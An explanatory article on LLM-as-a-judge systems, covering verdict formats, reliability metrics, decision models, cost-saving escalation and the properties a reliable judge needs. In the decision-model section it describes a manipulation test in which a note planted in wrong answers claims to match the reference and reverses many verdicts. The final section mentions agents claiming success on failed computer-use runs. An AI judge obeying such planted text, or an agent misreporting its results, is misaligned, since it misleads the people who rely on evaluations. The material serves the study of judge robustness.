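# LLM judges: how judging differs from generating, and what makes a model a reliable judge

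## What an LLM judge takes in and what it returns

An LLM judge is a large language model that reads a piece of work and some criteria, then returns a verdict on the work. The work may be an answer to a question, a summary, a computer program or the log of a task that another model carried out. The verdict may be "correct" or "incorrect", a score from 1 to 10, or a choice between two candidates. Developers use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which count the words a text shares with a reference text, work poorly on open-ended questions. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists the main uses as comparing models, supplying rewards for reinforcement learning, and filtering synthetic training data.

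### From the next token to a verdict

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, written $\Pr(x_i \mid x_0, \ldots, x_{i-1})$. A selection rule picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The simplest rule, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out, always picks the most probable token. Other rules draw at random from the distribution, after a setting called temperature has reshaped it. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a low temperature makes the likely tokens even more probable, so the output becomes more predictable. With random drawing, the same prompt can produce different essays or different verdicts on different runs.

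The same machinery can classify. A Stanford textbook chapter, *Transformers and Large Language Models*, gives the case of sentiment: show the model a sentence, ask for its sentiment, and see whether "positive" or "negative" has the higher probability as the next word. A judge does much the same with a longer input. (Some judges stop at those probabilities and write no text.)

The model that produces the work is the generator. It and the judge may be copies of the same network, but they have different jobs:

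| | Generator | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in | a request | a work $x$ and a context $C$ |
| Returns | a text | a verdict $y = J(x, C)$ |
| Possible outputs | about $10^{1000}$ texts of 200 tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000 | often two, three or ten |
| Success by blind guessing | practically never | often a half or a third of the time |

The context $C$ holds the original request, the criteria and perhaps a reference answer, which is a trusted answer for comparison. It may also include examples of good judging. Under the definition from You and colleagues, $x$ and $C$ are the only evidence. If an agent reports that it has saved a file, a judge of this kind receives the report but can't inspect the disk. If a medical answer names a dose, the judge can check it only against the supplied text and whatever it retains from training. You and colleagues use the term "agent-as-a-judge" only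 for systems that make explicit checks before deciding, such as running the code or looking up the source.

### One judged item

The phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which includes an example that shows every step of a judgment. The problem is to find the total price of five novels at 20 dollars each, three history books at 30 dollars each and two philosophy books at 45 dollars each. Assistant A answered 115 dollars and Assistant B answered 295 dollars, but the correct total is 280 dollars.

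A program pastes the question and both answers into a template. The template opens with an instruction to act as an impartial judge and weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, without favouring an answer for its position, its length or the assistant's name. The judge must give a short explanation and then a verdict, written as the letter A, B or C (for a tie) inside double square brackets.

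GPT-4, the judge here, generated its reply token by token, like any other text. It first wrote that Assistant B was correct, then calculated the three subtotals as 100, 90 and 90, gave their sum as 295, and ended with a bracketed B. The scoring program searches the reply for that letter, ignores the rest, and records a win for Assistant B.

Neither answer was right, so the two tied on correctness. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same sum without the two answers, it got 280. The wrong total in the prompt had evidently biased GPT-4's arithmetic towards that total.

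The last step can fail too. A person can understand a reply such as "Answer A is better than answer B", but a program looking for brackets can't find the verdict in it. Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023, broke the format in 22.5% to 78.8% of cases, depending on the prompt. Later models still have this problem. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues lost about 9.7% of the verdicts from their 14 judges to missing or mismatched fields.

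### Judging formats

*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sorts judging by the number of candidates in the prompt. Judging is pointwise with one candidate, pairwise with two, and listwise with more.

Pointwise judging requires an absolute standard, because the judge sees each answer alone and a score of 7 has to mean the same on the first answer as on the five-hundredth. Zheng and colleagues warn that such scores may miss fine differences between two answers and may drift if the judge model changes. The big advantage of pointwise judging is its low cost, since each answer needs only one call.

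In pairwise judging, the judge decides only which of two works is better, without measuring either against an absolute standard. This is often easier, but the result is less informative because the winner may still be wrong, as in the bookshop example. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of competitors, so six models make 15 pairs per question and twenty make 190. The order of the two works can also affect the result, which is called position bias. To guard against it, Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times and a tie otherwise.

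Either format can include a reference answer. The judge then has to decide whether two texts agree in substance, which is much easier than solving the problem. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, the judge is the open model Qwen3-32B. It receives the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, and returns yes or no. On a sample of 300 answers, it matched the human label 92.67% of the time.

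Zheng and colleagues tested how much a reference helps in a small experiment on ten mathematics questions, each judged with the candidate answers in both orders. With the ordinary template, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem first cut the failures to 6, though it sometimes copied a candidate's mistake into its own working. Showing it a reference instead cut them to 3. GPT-4 had written the reference itself beforehand, without seeing the candidate answers, so the improvement came from separating solving from judging and required no outside knowledge.

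### Measuring a judge

Suppose a judge marks 100 answers, of which 80 are correct. It accepts 76 of the correct answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones, and rejects the rest. For comparison, a second judge accepts all 100 without reading them.

| Measure | What it computes | The judge | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right verdicts ÷ all verdicts | 84% | 80% |
| True positive rate | correct works accepted ÷ correct works | 95% | 100% |
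| True negative rate | wrong works rejected ÷ wrong works | 40% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of the two rates | 67.5% | 50% |
| F1 | 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN) | 90.5% | 88.9% |
| Cohen's kappa | agreement beyond chance | 0.41 | 0 |

(TP stands for correct works accepted, FP for wrong works accepted and FN for correct works rejected.)

The judge's accuracy of 84% is only four points higher than it would get by marking every answer correct without reading any. It misses 12 of the 20 wrong answers, which accuracy obscures because wrong answers are few. F1 obscures this even more when "correct" is the positive class, because the formula leaves out the judge's 8 correct rejections. F1 also depends on which class is called positive. If it is "wrong", the same 100 verdicts give an F1 of 50% instead of about 90%.

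Real judges can look worse than this one. Jain and colleagues had 14 models check feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have been about 92.5% accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest true negative rate, 53.5%, but also the lowest true positive rate, 83.8%. Those rates imply an accuracy of roughly 82%, about ten points lower than accepting everything.

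Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, draw out what this does to comparisons between generators. If a share $x$ of a generator's answers is truly correct, the judge will report a share

$$y = \text{TPR} \cdot x + (1 - \text{TNR}) \cdot (1 - x).$$

The judge in the example therefore reports 88% for a generator whose true score is 80%, and 91.5% for one whose true score is 90%. The reported gap of 3.5 points is the true gap of 10 multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1, here 0.35, which statisticians call Youden's J. Balanced accuracy is J rescaled, $(J+1)/2$, which is why Collot and colleagues argue for choosing judges by it. In their simulation of 100,000 choices among three random judges, choosing by balanced accuracy found the judge that best ranked the generators 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. Someone for whom a false acceptance does far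 more harm than a false rejection still needs to see both rates. Pairwise tests mostly avoid the problem because each position can hold the better answer equally often, so plain accuracy is enough.

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

In the example, $p_o$ is 0.84. The judge accepts 88% of answers and 80% are correct, so $p_e = 0.88 \times 0.80 + 0.12 \times 0.20 = 0.728$, and kappa is 0.41. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) gives the usual reading, in which 0.2 to 0.4 is "fair", 0.4 to 0.6 is "moderate", and 0.6 or more is "substantial". Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, handles more than two raters and ordered scores. Collot and colleagues object to using either measure where the correct answer is known, because what matters then is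 whether the judge is right, not whether it agrees with another rater, and because both measures can fall towards zero when one class is rare. Their objection seems fair for mathematics, but matters of taste have no correct answer, so one can only measure agreement.

Scores need a different measure, such as Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings and runs from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse). If people rank four essays 1, 2, 3, 4 and the judge ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, the correlation is 0.8. It ignores the level of the scores, so a judge that scores every essay two points higher than people do still gets a 1. This doesn't matter if the scores are only used to rank the essays, but with a pass mark, some essays that should fail could pass.

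Calibration concerns the judge's confidence. One can ask the judge for a percentage, run it ten times and count how often the majority verdict appears, or read off the probabilities of the verdict tokens. Expected calibration error then sorts the $N$ verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size $n_i$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N} \, \lvert \text{acc}(i) - \text{conf}(i) \rvert.$$

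If the judge in the example claimed 90% confidence every time, its calibration error would be 6 points. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs on hard questions, with one objectively correct answer in each pair. Qwen3-235B, the most accurate model, was right on 77% of pairs and had a calibration error of about 12 points. GPT-4o was right on 50% and had an error of 39 points.

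### The 2023 result and what became of it

Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from creative writing to mathematics. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time on the first turn, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. The common claim that LLM judges agree with people as often as people agree with each other comes from these results.

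The result established that, for chat answers of that period, a strong model's preferences could substitute for those of one more voter. However, agreement ranged from 70% when the two competing models were close in quality to nearly 100% when one was far better, so easy pairs raised the average.

Zheng and colleagues point out that their human baseline is also easier to beat than it looks. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, so human agreement is one third. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, so it scores higher than the humans just by siding with the majority. A fairer ceiling is how often the majority's choice matches an individual voter's, which was 90% on the first turn of MT-Bench, excluding ties.

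He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, corrected for this on three software-engineering benchmarks by comparing each person with the median of the other raters, as is done when comparing a judge with the panel. The best judge from each original study then scored below the human baseline overall, and neither newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) nor judging by several agents brought a consistent gain. GPT-4-turbo's apparent advantage over people in judging the content of disputed code summaries came from selecting items on which the other raters disagreed, because a held-out human put in the judge's place showed the same advantage.

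Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) re-tested MT-Bench with 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*. They found agreement of 79% to 85% without ties, but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the difference to chance agreement, which they set at about one third. Chance agreement at that level would not lower kappa so far, since 85% agreement would still give a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the gap probably comes from the ties, which the percentage leaves out and kappa apparently includes. The kappas are also not clearly worse than those between humans, since *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of just 0.478 between the human voters on MT-Bench.

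The more serious limit is that the votes recorded preference. A voter may prefer a false answer, and a judge that matches the voter will then be wrong too. Norman and colleagues ran the same 21 judges on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge picks the correct answer, and the kappas were more spread out, from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 at matching people's preferences on MT-Bench but twentieth at picking the correct answer on JudgeBench.

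## Language models used as discriminators

When researchers call a judge "generative" or "discriminative", they may be describing what the model has learned, what task it is used for, or what form its output takes. Most LLM judges are generative models used for a discriminative task.

### Three meanings of "generative" and "discriminative"

The statistical sense is the oldest and concerns classifiers, which assign a label $y$ to an input $x$. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) defines a generative classifier as one that learns the joint probability $p(x, y)$ and then applies Bayes' rule to get $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input. A discriminative classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$ directly.

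Suppose that 80% of the answers to a question are correct, and that the word "obviously" appears in 10% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. A generative classifier learns these three figures and combines them:

$$p(\text{correct} \mid \text{obviously}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.3} \approx 0.57.$$

A discriminative classifier learns only that 57% of answers containing "obviously" are correct. It has less to learn, but it doesn't learn what a typical correct or wrong answer looks like.

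Ng and Jordan compared naive Bayes, a simple generative classifier, with logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart. With unlimited data, logistic regression makes no more errors than naive Bayes and usually fewer. But naive Bayes can approach its best performance with a number of training examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of input features, while logistic regression needs a number proportional to the number of features itself. Naive Bayes may therefore be more accurate until the training set is large enough for logistic regression to overtake it. Xue and Titterington questioned how reliable this pattern is in their *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) revisited the comparison in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, using simple classifiers on top of a large pre-trained model.

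A language model is generative in the statistical sense, because it assigns a probability to any text. If the text is a prompt $x$ followed by a verdict $y$, that probability splits into two factors:

$$p(x, y) = p(x) \, p(y \mid x).$$

A judge uses only the probability of the label given the answer, which the network computes directly, without Bayes' rule. To use the same network as a generative classifier, one would put the label first and compare the answer's probability after "a correct answer" with its probability after "a wrong answer".

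The second sense is about the role. A generator makes work, and a discriminator tells good work from bad. The third is about output, and it is the usual one in research on judges. In Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, a "generative judge" writes its judgment as text and a "discriminative judge" returns a number. The three senses vary independently:

| System | What it has learned | Role | Output |
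|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes spam filter | joint probability of words and labels | discriminator | a label |
| Claude Opus 5.5 writing an essay | probability of texts | generator | text |
| Claude Opus 5.5 judging an essay | probability of texts | discriminator | text |
| Reward model | which of two answers is better | discriminator | a score |
| Decision model | probability of each option | discriminator | probabilities |

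### Four ways to read out a verdict

The GPT-4 judge in the bookshop example wrote its reasoning first and its verdict last. Each token a judge writes becomes input for the next, so the judge can use a subtotal it worked out earlier (or repeat a mistake). Newer models do much of their reasoning in a separate stretch of "thinking" before the reply. A developer who also wants a probability has to ask for one, and the judge then writes "0.85" as text, like the rest of its answer.

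A second method skips the writing and reads the verdict off the next-token probabilities, as in the sentiment example. The network runs once, on a prompt that ends with something like "Answer:". Suppose A has 0.30 and B has 0.10, with the rest spread over other words. The program ignores those other words and rescales:

$$P(A) = \frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.10} = 0.75.$$

The verdict is A, with 75% confidence. This method works on any model whose token probabilities are available, but a model that hasn't been trained to judge may do it badly. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested it on Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text. The model scored 60.9% on JudgeBench and 49.9% on LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can tell which of two answers follows the instructions. Guessing scores 50% on both.

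A third option is to change the network. The last layer of a language model normally produces one number for every token in the vocabulary. A reward model has a scoring head instead, which is a layer that produces a single number for the whole text. Training uses pairs of answers to a request $q$, a better one $r^+$ and a worse one $r^-$, and penalises the model unless the better answer scores higher by some margin $m$. One such penalty, which Zhou and colleagues use as a baseline, is

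$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; m - (s(q, r^+) - s(q, r^-))\bigr).$$

With a margin of 1, scores of 2.3 and 1.8 give a penalty of 0.5, and scores of 3.0 and 1.8 give none. The penalty depends only on the difference between scores, so a score of 2.3 means nothing by itself and isn't a probability. A scoring head that reads each answer separately has no position bias, but it can't write out any reasoning before it scores. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8B reward model. It scored 94.0% on RewardBench, a set of mostly ordinary preference pairs, and GPT-6 Astra scored 92.5%. On JudgeBench, the reward model scored 71.1% and GPT-6 scored 93.1%.

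Decision models are the newest kind. The company TypeSafe introduced the first, Jev, in September 2026, and dozens of others followed within weeks. A request to Jev contains some text and one or more questions about it, each of a fixed type: yes or no, a choice between named options, or a level on an ordered scale. Jev processes the input once and generates no text. In an example from Li and colleagues, the input text contains a claim that 11 crates arrived and a ledger entry recording a delivery of 11 crates, and the options are "supported", "contradicted" and "unknown". Jev returned 1.0 for "supported" and 0 for the others.

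Computationally this is close to comparing token probabilities, and the main difference is the training. TypeSafe has not published details of Jev's training, but an open imitation, Kev-4B, adds a small set of weights and a new output layer to Qwen3.5-4B-Base. It was trained on classification tasks and similar records, with no human preferences between answers. Subramanian found that this raised accuracy from 49.9% to 71.8% on LLMBar and from 60.9% to 66.6% on JudgeBench, and cut the calibration error from 0.204 to 0.058. But the base model without this training was slightly better at picking the best of four answers (60.7% against 57.3%). Much of the ability to judge seems to be in the base model already, and the training makes it easier to extract. The gain is smaller for bigger models. On a combined set of RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval, which tests whether evidence supports an answer,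 Li and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B scored 83.5% without further training, and nine decision models built on it scored 85.2% to 89.0%.

The probabilities depend on the question's format. When Li and colleagues put the same two-way question to Jev as a choice and as a yes-or-no question, the probabilities differed by 0.055 on average. A confidence threshold that suits one type of question may not suit another.

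### Fourteen decision models against four text-writing judges

Subramanian ran 14 decision models and four text-writing judges on eleven benchmarks, with the same instructions for all. The text-writing judges were Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning, and GPT-5.6 both with and without reasoning. They replied with only a verdict and a probability. The table gives accuracy on 350 JudgeBench pairs (averaged over both orders), accuracy with a reference answer, calibration error, and the share of correct verdicts that a planted note reversed.

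| Judge | Size | JudgeBench | With reference | Calibration error | Reversed by note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1-ultra | undisclosed | 84.6% | 93.4% | 0.030 | 0.4% |
| DReX-Max | 27B | 83.7% | 91.0% | 0.024 | 0.0% |
| Jev 1.14 | undisclosed | 82.3% | 91.4% | 0.019 | 23.3% |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | 27B | 81.1% | 93.1% | 0.038 | 4.7% |
| Mercury-Decide | undisclosed | 79.7% | 92.9% | 0.067 | 49.0% |
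| d1 | undisclosed | 77.6% | 92.3% | 0.031 | 4.2% |
| DReX v2.0 | 35B | 77.4% | 90.9% | 0.060 | 27.8% |
| Span-02 | 26B | 77.1% | 87.1% | 0.102 | 20.2% |
| Clef | 27B | 76.0% | 91.0% | 0.132 | 17.7% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | undisclosed | 74.6% | 91.1% | 0.039 | 3.4% |
| pplx-flash 1.2 | 4.5B | 70.0% | 91.4% | 0.041 | 16.7% |
| DReX v1.5 | 9B | 69.1% | 90.3% | 0.112 | 17.7% |
| Clef-flash | 9B | 68.0% | 82.0% | 0.093 | 40.4% |
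| Kev-4B | 4B | 66.6% | 88.0% | 0.058 | 32.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | undisclosed | 70.1% | – | 0.056 | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | undisclosed | 84.4% | – | 0.075 | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | undisclosed | 93.1% | – | 0.038 | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | undisclosed | 94.7% | – | 0.087 | 0.4% |

On each of five benchmarks, none of the top five decision models differed significantly from GPT-5.6 with reasoning turned off. This does not show that they are equal, because the samples were so small that even a 6.6-point deficit was not statistically significant. All 14 decision models scored well below the two reasoning judges on JudgeBench.

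Jev had the lowest calibration error of any judge, which matters if a system uses the judge's confidence to decide what to do next. The comparison with the reasoning judges is not quite fair. Their figures are based on about 1,540 verdicts, which corresponds to JudgeBench and LLMBar alone, while Jev's is based on 4,864 verdicts and also covers two other benchmarks. Calibration is also different from accuracy, and Opus had the worst calibration of the text-writing judges but the best Brier score, 0.061 against Jev's 0.119. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so it depends on accuracy as well as calibration.

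To test resistance to manipulation, Subramanian took 300 pairs and appended to each wrong answer a note saying that it matched the reference solution and should win. Every judge had instructions to ignore such claims. Five decision models resisted about as well as the text-writing judges, and the other nine lost between 16.7% and 49.0% of their correct verdicts. Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, presumably because it treated the note as a sign that something was wrong. Writing text does not in itself protect a judge, since the note reversed 77.3% of the correct verdicts of Qwen3.5-4B, a small text-writing model.

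Replacing one question with many can help. Extra questions about the same text require little extra computation from a decision model, so Subramanian also tried checklists of about ten yes-or-no questions on each answer separately. The checklist raised Kev-4B's accuracy on LLMBar from 71.8% to 81.1% and cut the note's success rate against Jev from 23.3% to 4.9%. The strongest models' accuracy improved little.

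Giving the decision model a reference answer improved accuracy the most. GPT-5.6, with reasoning, solved each problem once, and the decision model then checked whether an answer's conclusion agreed with that solution. Eleven of the 14 models scored between 90.3% and 93.4% with the reference, compared with between 69.1% and 84.6% without it. These scores are close to the 93.1% that GPT-5.6 with reasoning gets as a judge. The method needs a question with one right answer. On a set of tasks with precise formatting instructions, Kev-4B scored 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist.

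Whether a reference saves money depends on how many answers share it. These are the costs per 1,000 JudgeBench verdicts, with Kev-4B priced at Jev's rate:

| Judge | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B, one call | 63.3% | $0.09 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 69.9% | $0.29 |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4% | $3.29 |
| Kev-4B with a reference | 88.0% | $4.47 |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 93.4% | $6.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | 94.7% | $13.33 |

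Nearly all of the $4.47 pays for the reference. When the task is to pick the best of 16 answers to one problem, one reference is enough for all 16. In that setting, Jev chose a correct answer for 90.8% of problems, at a cost of half a cent per problem. GPT-5.6 with reasoning did so for 91.2% at 8.3 cents, and Opus for 94.6% at 13.1 cents.

The evidence conflicts on whether a general leaderboard is useful for choosing a decision model. Subramanian found a correlation of 0.96 across 12 models between judging accuracy and the Jev Decision Index, which contains no judging tasks. Li and colleagues used an earlier edition of the index and found a rank correlation of only 0.12 across 17 models. The 12 models ranged from very weak to strong, whereas most of the 17 came from near the top. The index can probably rule out bad judges, but it is a poor guide to choosing among good ones.

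### Reasoning and size

Decision models are often smaller than reasoning judges, are trained differently, and can't reason before answering. To separate the effects of these differences, Subramanian tested Qwen3.5-4B, the instruction-following version of the model Kev-4B is built on, as a judge that writes its verdict as text. It scored 65.6% on JudgeBench when it had to answer immediately, almost the same as Kev-4B's 66.6%, and 84.0% when it could first write up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning.

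The two Qwen figures aren't fully comparable, because the 65.6% averages over both orders of the answers while the 84.0% comes from only one. A single call without reasoning scored 62.9%, so the like-for-like gain is probably nearer 21 points than 18. In 63% of cases, the model hadn't finished reasoning when its budget ran out, and the program made it answer from its partial reasoning. Those forced verdicts were right 82.8% of the time, and the others 86.0%. The model also improved on LLMBar (67.3% to 84.7%) and at choosing the best of four answers (72.3% to 85.0%).

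At this size, writing a verdict as text gives no clear advantage over returning it as a probability. Reasoning before the verdict helps, but it is slow. The reasoning model took a median of 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop, compared with 0.7 seconds for Kev-4B.

Subramanian concludes that Kev-4B's weakness is a gap in reasoning, not in size. The reasoning gap is well supported, but size clearly matters too, and the two look like partial substitutes. GPT-5.6, a stronger model, scored 84.4% without reasoning, about the same as the 4B model scored with 3,000 extra tokens of reasoning. With reasoning, GPT-5.6 scored 93.1%, well above the 4B model's score. Among the decision models, the three at 27B scored 76.0% to 83.7%, and the two under 5B scored 66.6% and 70.0%, although their training also differed.

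Li and colleagues found that Jev and GPT-6 scored within about two points of each other on tasks where the verdict can be read directly from the text, such as judging chat quality, judging refusals of harmful requests, and checking an answer against supplied evidence. Jev was 7.0 points behind on expert knowledge, 12.9 on code, 14.3 on mathematics and 27.6 on logic puzzles. Within code, both judges scored 99% to 100% on pairs where the bug was visible in the text, but Jev was 21.4 points behind on competitive programming problems, where a judge has to trace what the program does.

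Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench to test judges for 12 biases, including preferences for longer answers, citations, attractive formatting and a confident tone. For most of these biases, a model rewrites a pair of answers so that the worse one gains the favored feature and the better one loses it. The bias sensitivity rate is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong. Among existing judges, it ranged from 10.2% to 42.4% for the 11 that write text and from 11.4% to 26.6% for the seven that use a scoring head.

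Zhou and colleagues then trained both kinds of judge on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B. Accuracy rose with size for both. The text-writing judges also became noticeably less sensitive to bias as they grew, while the scoring-head judges had low sensitivity at every size, varying only slightly. The researchers suggest that this stability comes from training on score differences.

Their ablation suggests that the data matters more. All of these models were trained on examples of the biases. At 7B, a scoring head trained on score differences had a sensitivity of 30.4% or 33.3% without those examples, depending on the exact objective, and 12.2% or 14.4% with them. The flat line therefore describes scoring heads trained to resist these biases, and an ordinary reward model might behave differently. Training also explains much of the spread among the seven existing reward models, since all have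 about 8B parameters but the worst is more than twice as sensitive as the best.

### Accepting confident verdicts and escalating the rest

If a cheap judge is wrong mostly when it is unsure, one can keep its confident verdicts and send the rest to a better judge. Li and colleagues tested this with Jev as the cheap judge and GPT-6 as the better one. In their timing test, 1,000 verdicts cost 4.4 cents with Jev and $12.18 with GPT-6.

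Jev first judges each pair in both orders. Let $p_1(x, y)$ be its probability for the answer shown first when $x$ comes before $y$. The averaged probability that A is better is

$$\bar{p}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[p_1(A, B) + 1 - p_1(B, A)\bigr].$$

Suppose Jev gives A 0.97 when A comes first, and gives B 0.15 when B comes first, which leaves 0.85 for A. The average for A is 0.91, which is above a threshold of 0.9, so Jev's verdict stands. If Jev had given B 0.40 in the second call, the average for A would be 0.785, and GPT-6 would judge the pair without seeing Jev's answer.

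Li and colleagues fixed the threshold at 0.9 using 96 pairs and then applied it to 1,610 others:

| Pairs | Jev alone | Jev, then GPT-6 | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Share of GPT-6's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
| All | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 41.4% |

A combination of two judges can beat the stronger one because they make different mistakes. But some of the combination's advantage on RewardBench may come from wrong labels. A person who couldn't see the labels or verdicts reviewed 29 RewardBench pairs on which Jev and GPT-6 disagreed, and sided with GPT-6 on 17 and with Jev on five. The safer conclusion is that the combination is as accurate as the stronger judge for less than half the price.

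The saving shrinks when the cheap judge is weak. In a live test on 570 harder pairs, Jev alone scored 76.1%. The combination matched GPT-6's 90.2%, but it escalated 74% of the pairs, so it saved only a quarter of the cost.

For that test, Li and colleagues chose a threshold for each of two sets of problems from 100 labelled pairs, with a rule that allows for bad luck in so small a sample. For each pair, $d$ is 1 if only the combination is right, −1 if only GPT-6 is right, and 0 otherwise. The rule picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

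$$\bar{d} - 1.645 \, \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}} \ge -0.02,$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average of $d$, $s_d$ is its standard deviation and $n$ is the number of pairs. On one set, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points to GPT-6, which looks acceptable, but the left-hand side came to −0.043. The rule therefore moved up to 0.95. In simulations, choosing by the average alone produced a policy that lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of trials. With the stricter rule and about 100 labels, this happened in about 5%.

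Subramanian got similar results with Opus as the second judge. On LLMBar, pplx-decider escalated 17% of pairs and matched Opus's accuracy of 91.7%. Kev-4B, whose confidence predicts its errors less well, had to escalate 80% to reach 91.0%. On a best-of-four benchmark, Jev escalated nothing at the threshold chosen on the development items, so accuracy stayed at 82.0%, compared with 90.5% for Opus alone.

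Escalation fails when the first judge is confidently wrong. A useful measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 means that confidence doesn't distinguish them at all. Li and colleagues found that this was 0.84 for Jev on pairs written in matching styles, but 0.76 when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. It was 0.498 when the task was to spot made-up claims in general prose with no reference. On that task, Jev agreed with the human labels 53.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. GPT-5.4, a stronger judge, did little better, agreeing 56.0% of the time with an average confidence of 0.96.

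## What a judge must be good at

A generator needs only one good output for each request. If it has learned one method of proving a theorem, it can use that method every time, and its output won't show whether it can follow the others. A judge may receive a proof that uses any method and may contain any mistake, and it has to return the right verdict each time.

If $y^*(x, C)$ is the correct verdict on a work $x$ in context $C$, the two success rates are

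$$\Pr_{x \sim G}[x \text{ is good}] \;\text{ for a generator,} \qquad \Pr_{x \sim D}[J(x, C) = y^*(x, C)] \;\text{ for a judge.}$$

$G$ is the generator's own distribution of works, so training can concentrate it on what the model does well. $D$ depends on who submits the works. *SLMJury* (2026), for instance, found that small judges sometimes rejected correct solutions to competition mathematics problems when the solutions used uncommon notation or a non-standard derivation.

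*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a judge's accuracy depends on which model wrote the flawed answer. Seven judges compared pairs of answers in which GPT-4o had planted an error in the worse one. For 200 of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote a replacement for the flawed answer, following the same instructions, and the correct answer stayed the same. A GPT-4o rater scored the two sets of errors as about equally subtle, yet accuracy fell by 17.8 points on average and by as much as 40. Every judge did worse, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which lost 22 points on factual errors it had written itself. The ranking of the judges mostly held, except on omissions. A test like this can show which judge is better, but its percentages apply only to errors like the ones in the test.

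A verdict can go wrong because the judge misses something in the work, applies the wrong standard, or reacts to something other than quality. Its confidence can be wrong as well. This gives six requirements:

| Property | What it requires | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing errors | The verdict changes when the work gets materially worse | True negative rate, or planted errors |
| Applying the stated criterion | The verdict follows from the criteria supplied | Change the criteria or their format and compare verdicts |
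| Stability | Order and wording make no difference | Swap or reword, then subtract random variation |
| Calibration | Confidence matches accuracy | Calibration error |
| Impartiality | The author makes no difference | Change the names or descriptions of the authors |
| Resistance to embedded instructions | Text in the work never acts as an instruction | Share of correct verdicts that planted text reverses |

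A judge also has to produce a verdict that a program can read. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) first tested 37 models for this, and seven failed. Among the rest, which of five judging prompts worked best depended on the model. They therefore use "judge" to mean a model and a prompt together, and all six properties belong to that combination.

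### Noticing errors

Judges tend to err by accepting bad work. The three best judges in *SLMJury* made 60% to 65% of their mistakes by accepting a wrong answer. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of agents that operate a computer, and found three wrongful acceptances for every wrongful rejection, or about two for the strongest judges. These judges relied more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, so they often accepted a failed run if the agent claimed success at the end. Such ratios also depend on how many failures the test contains.

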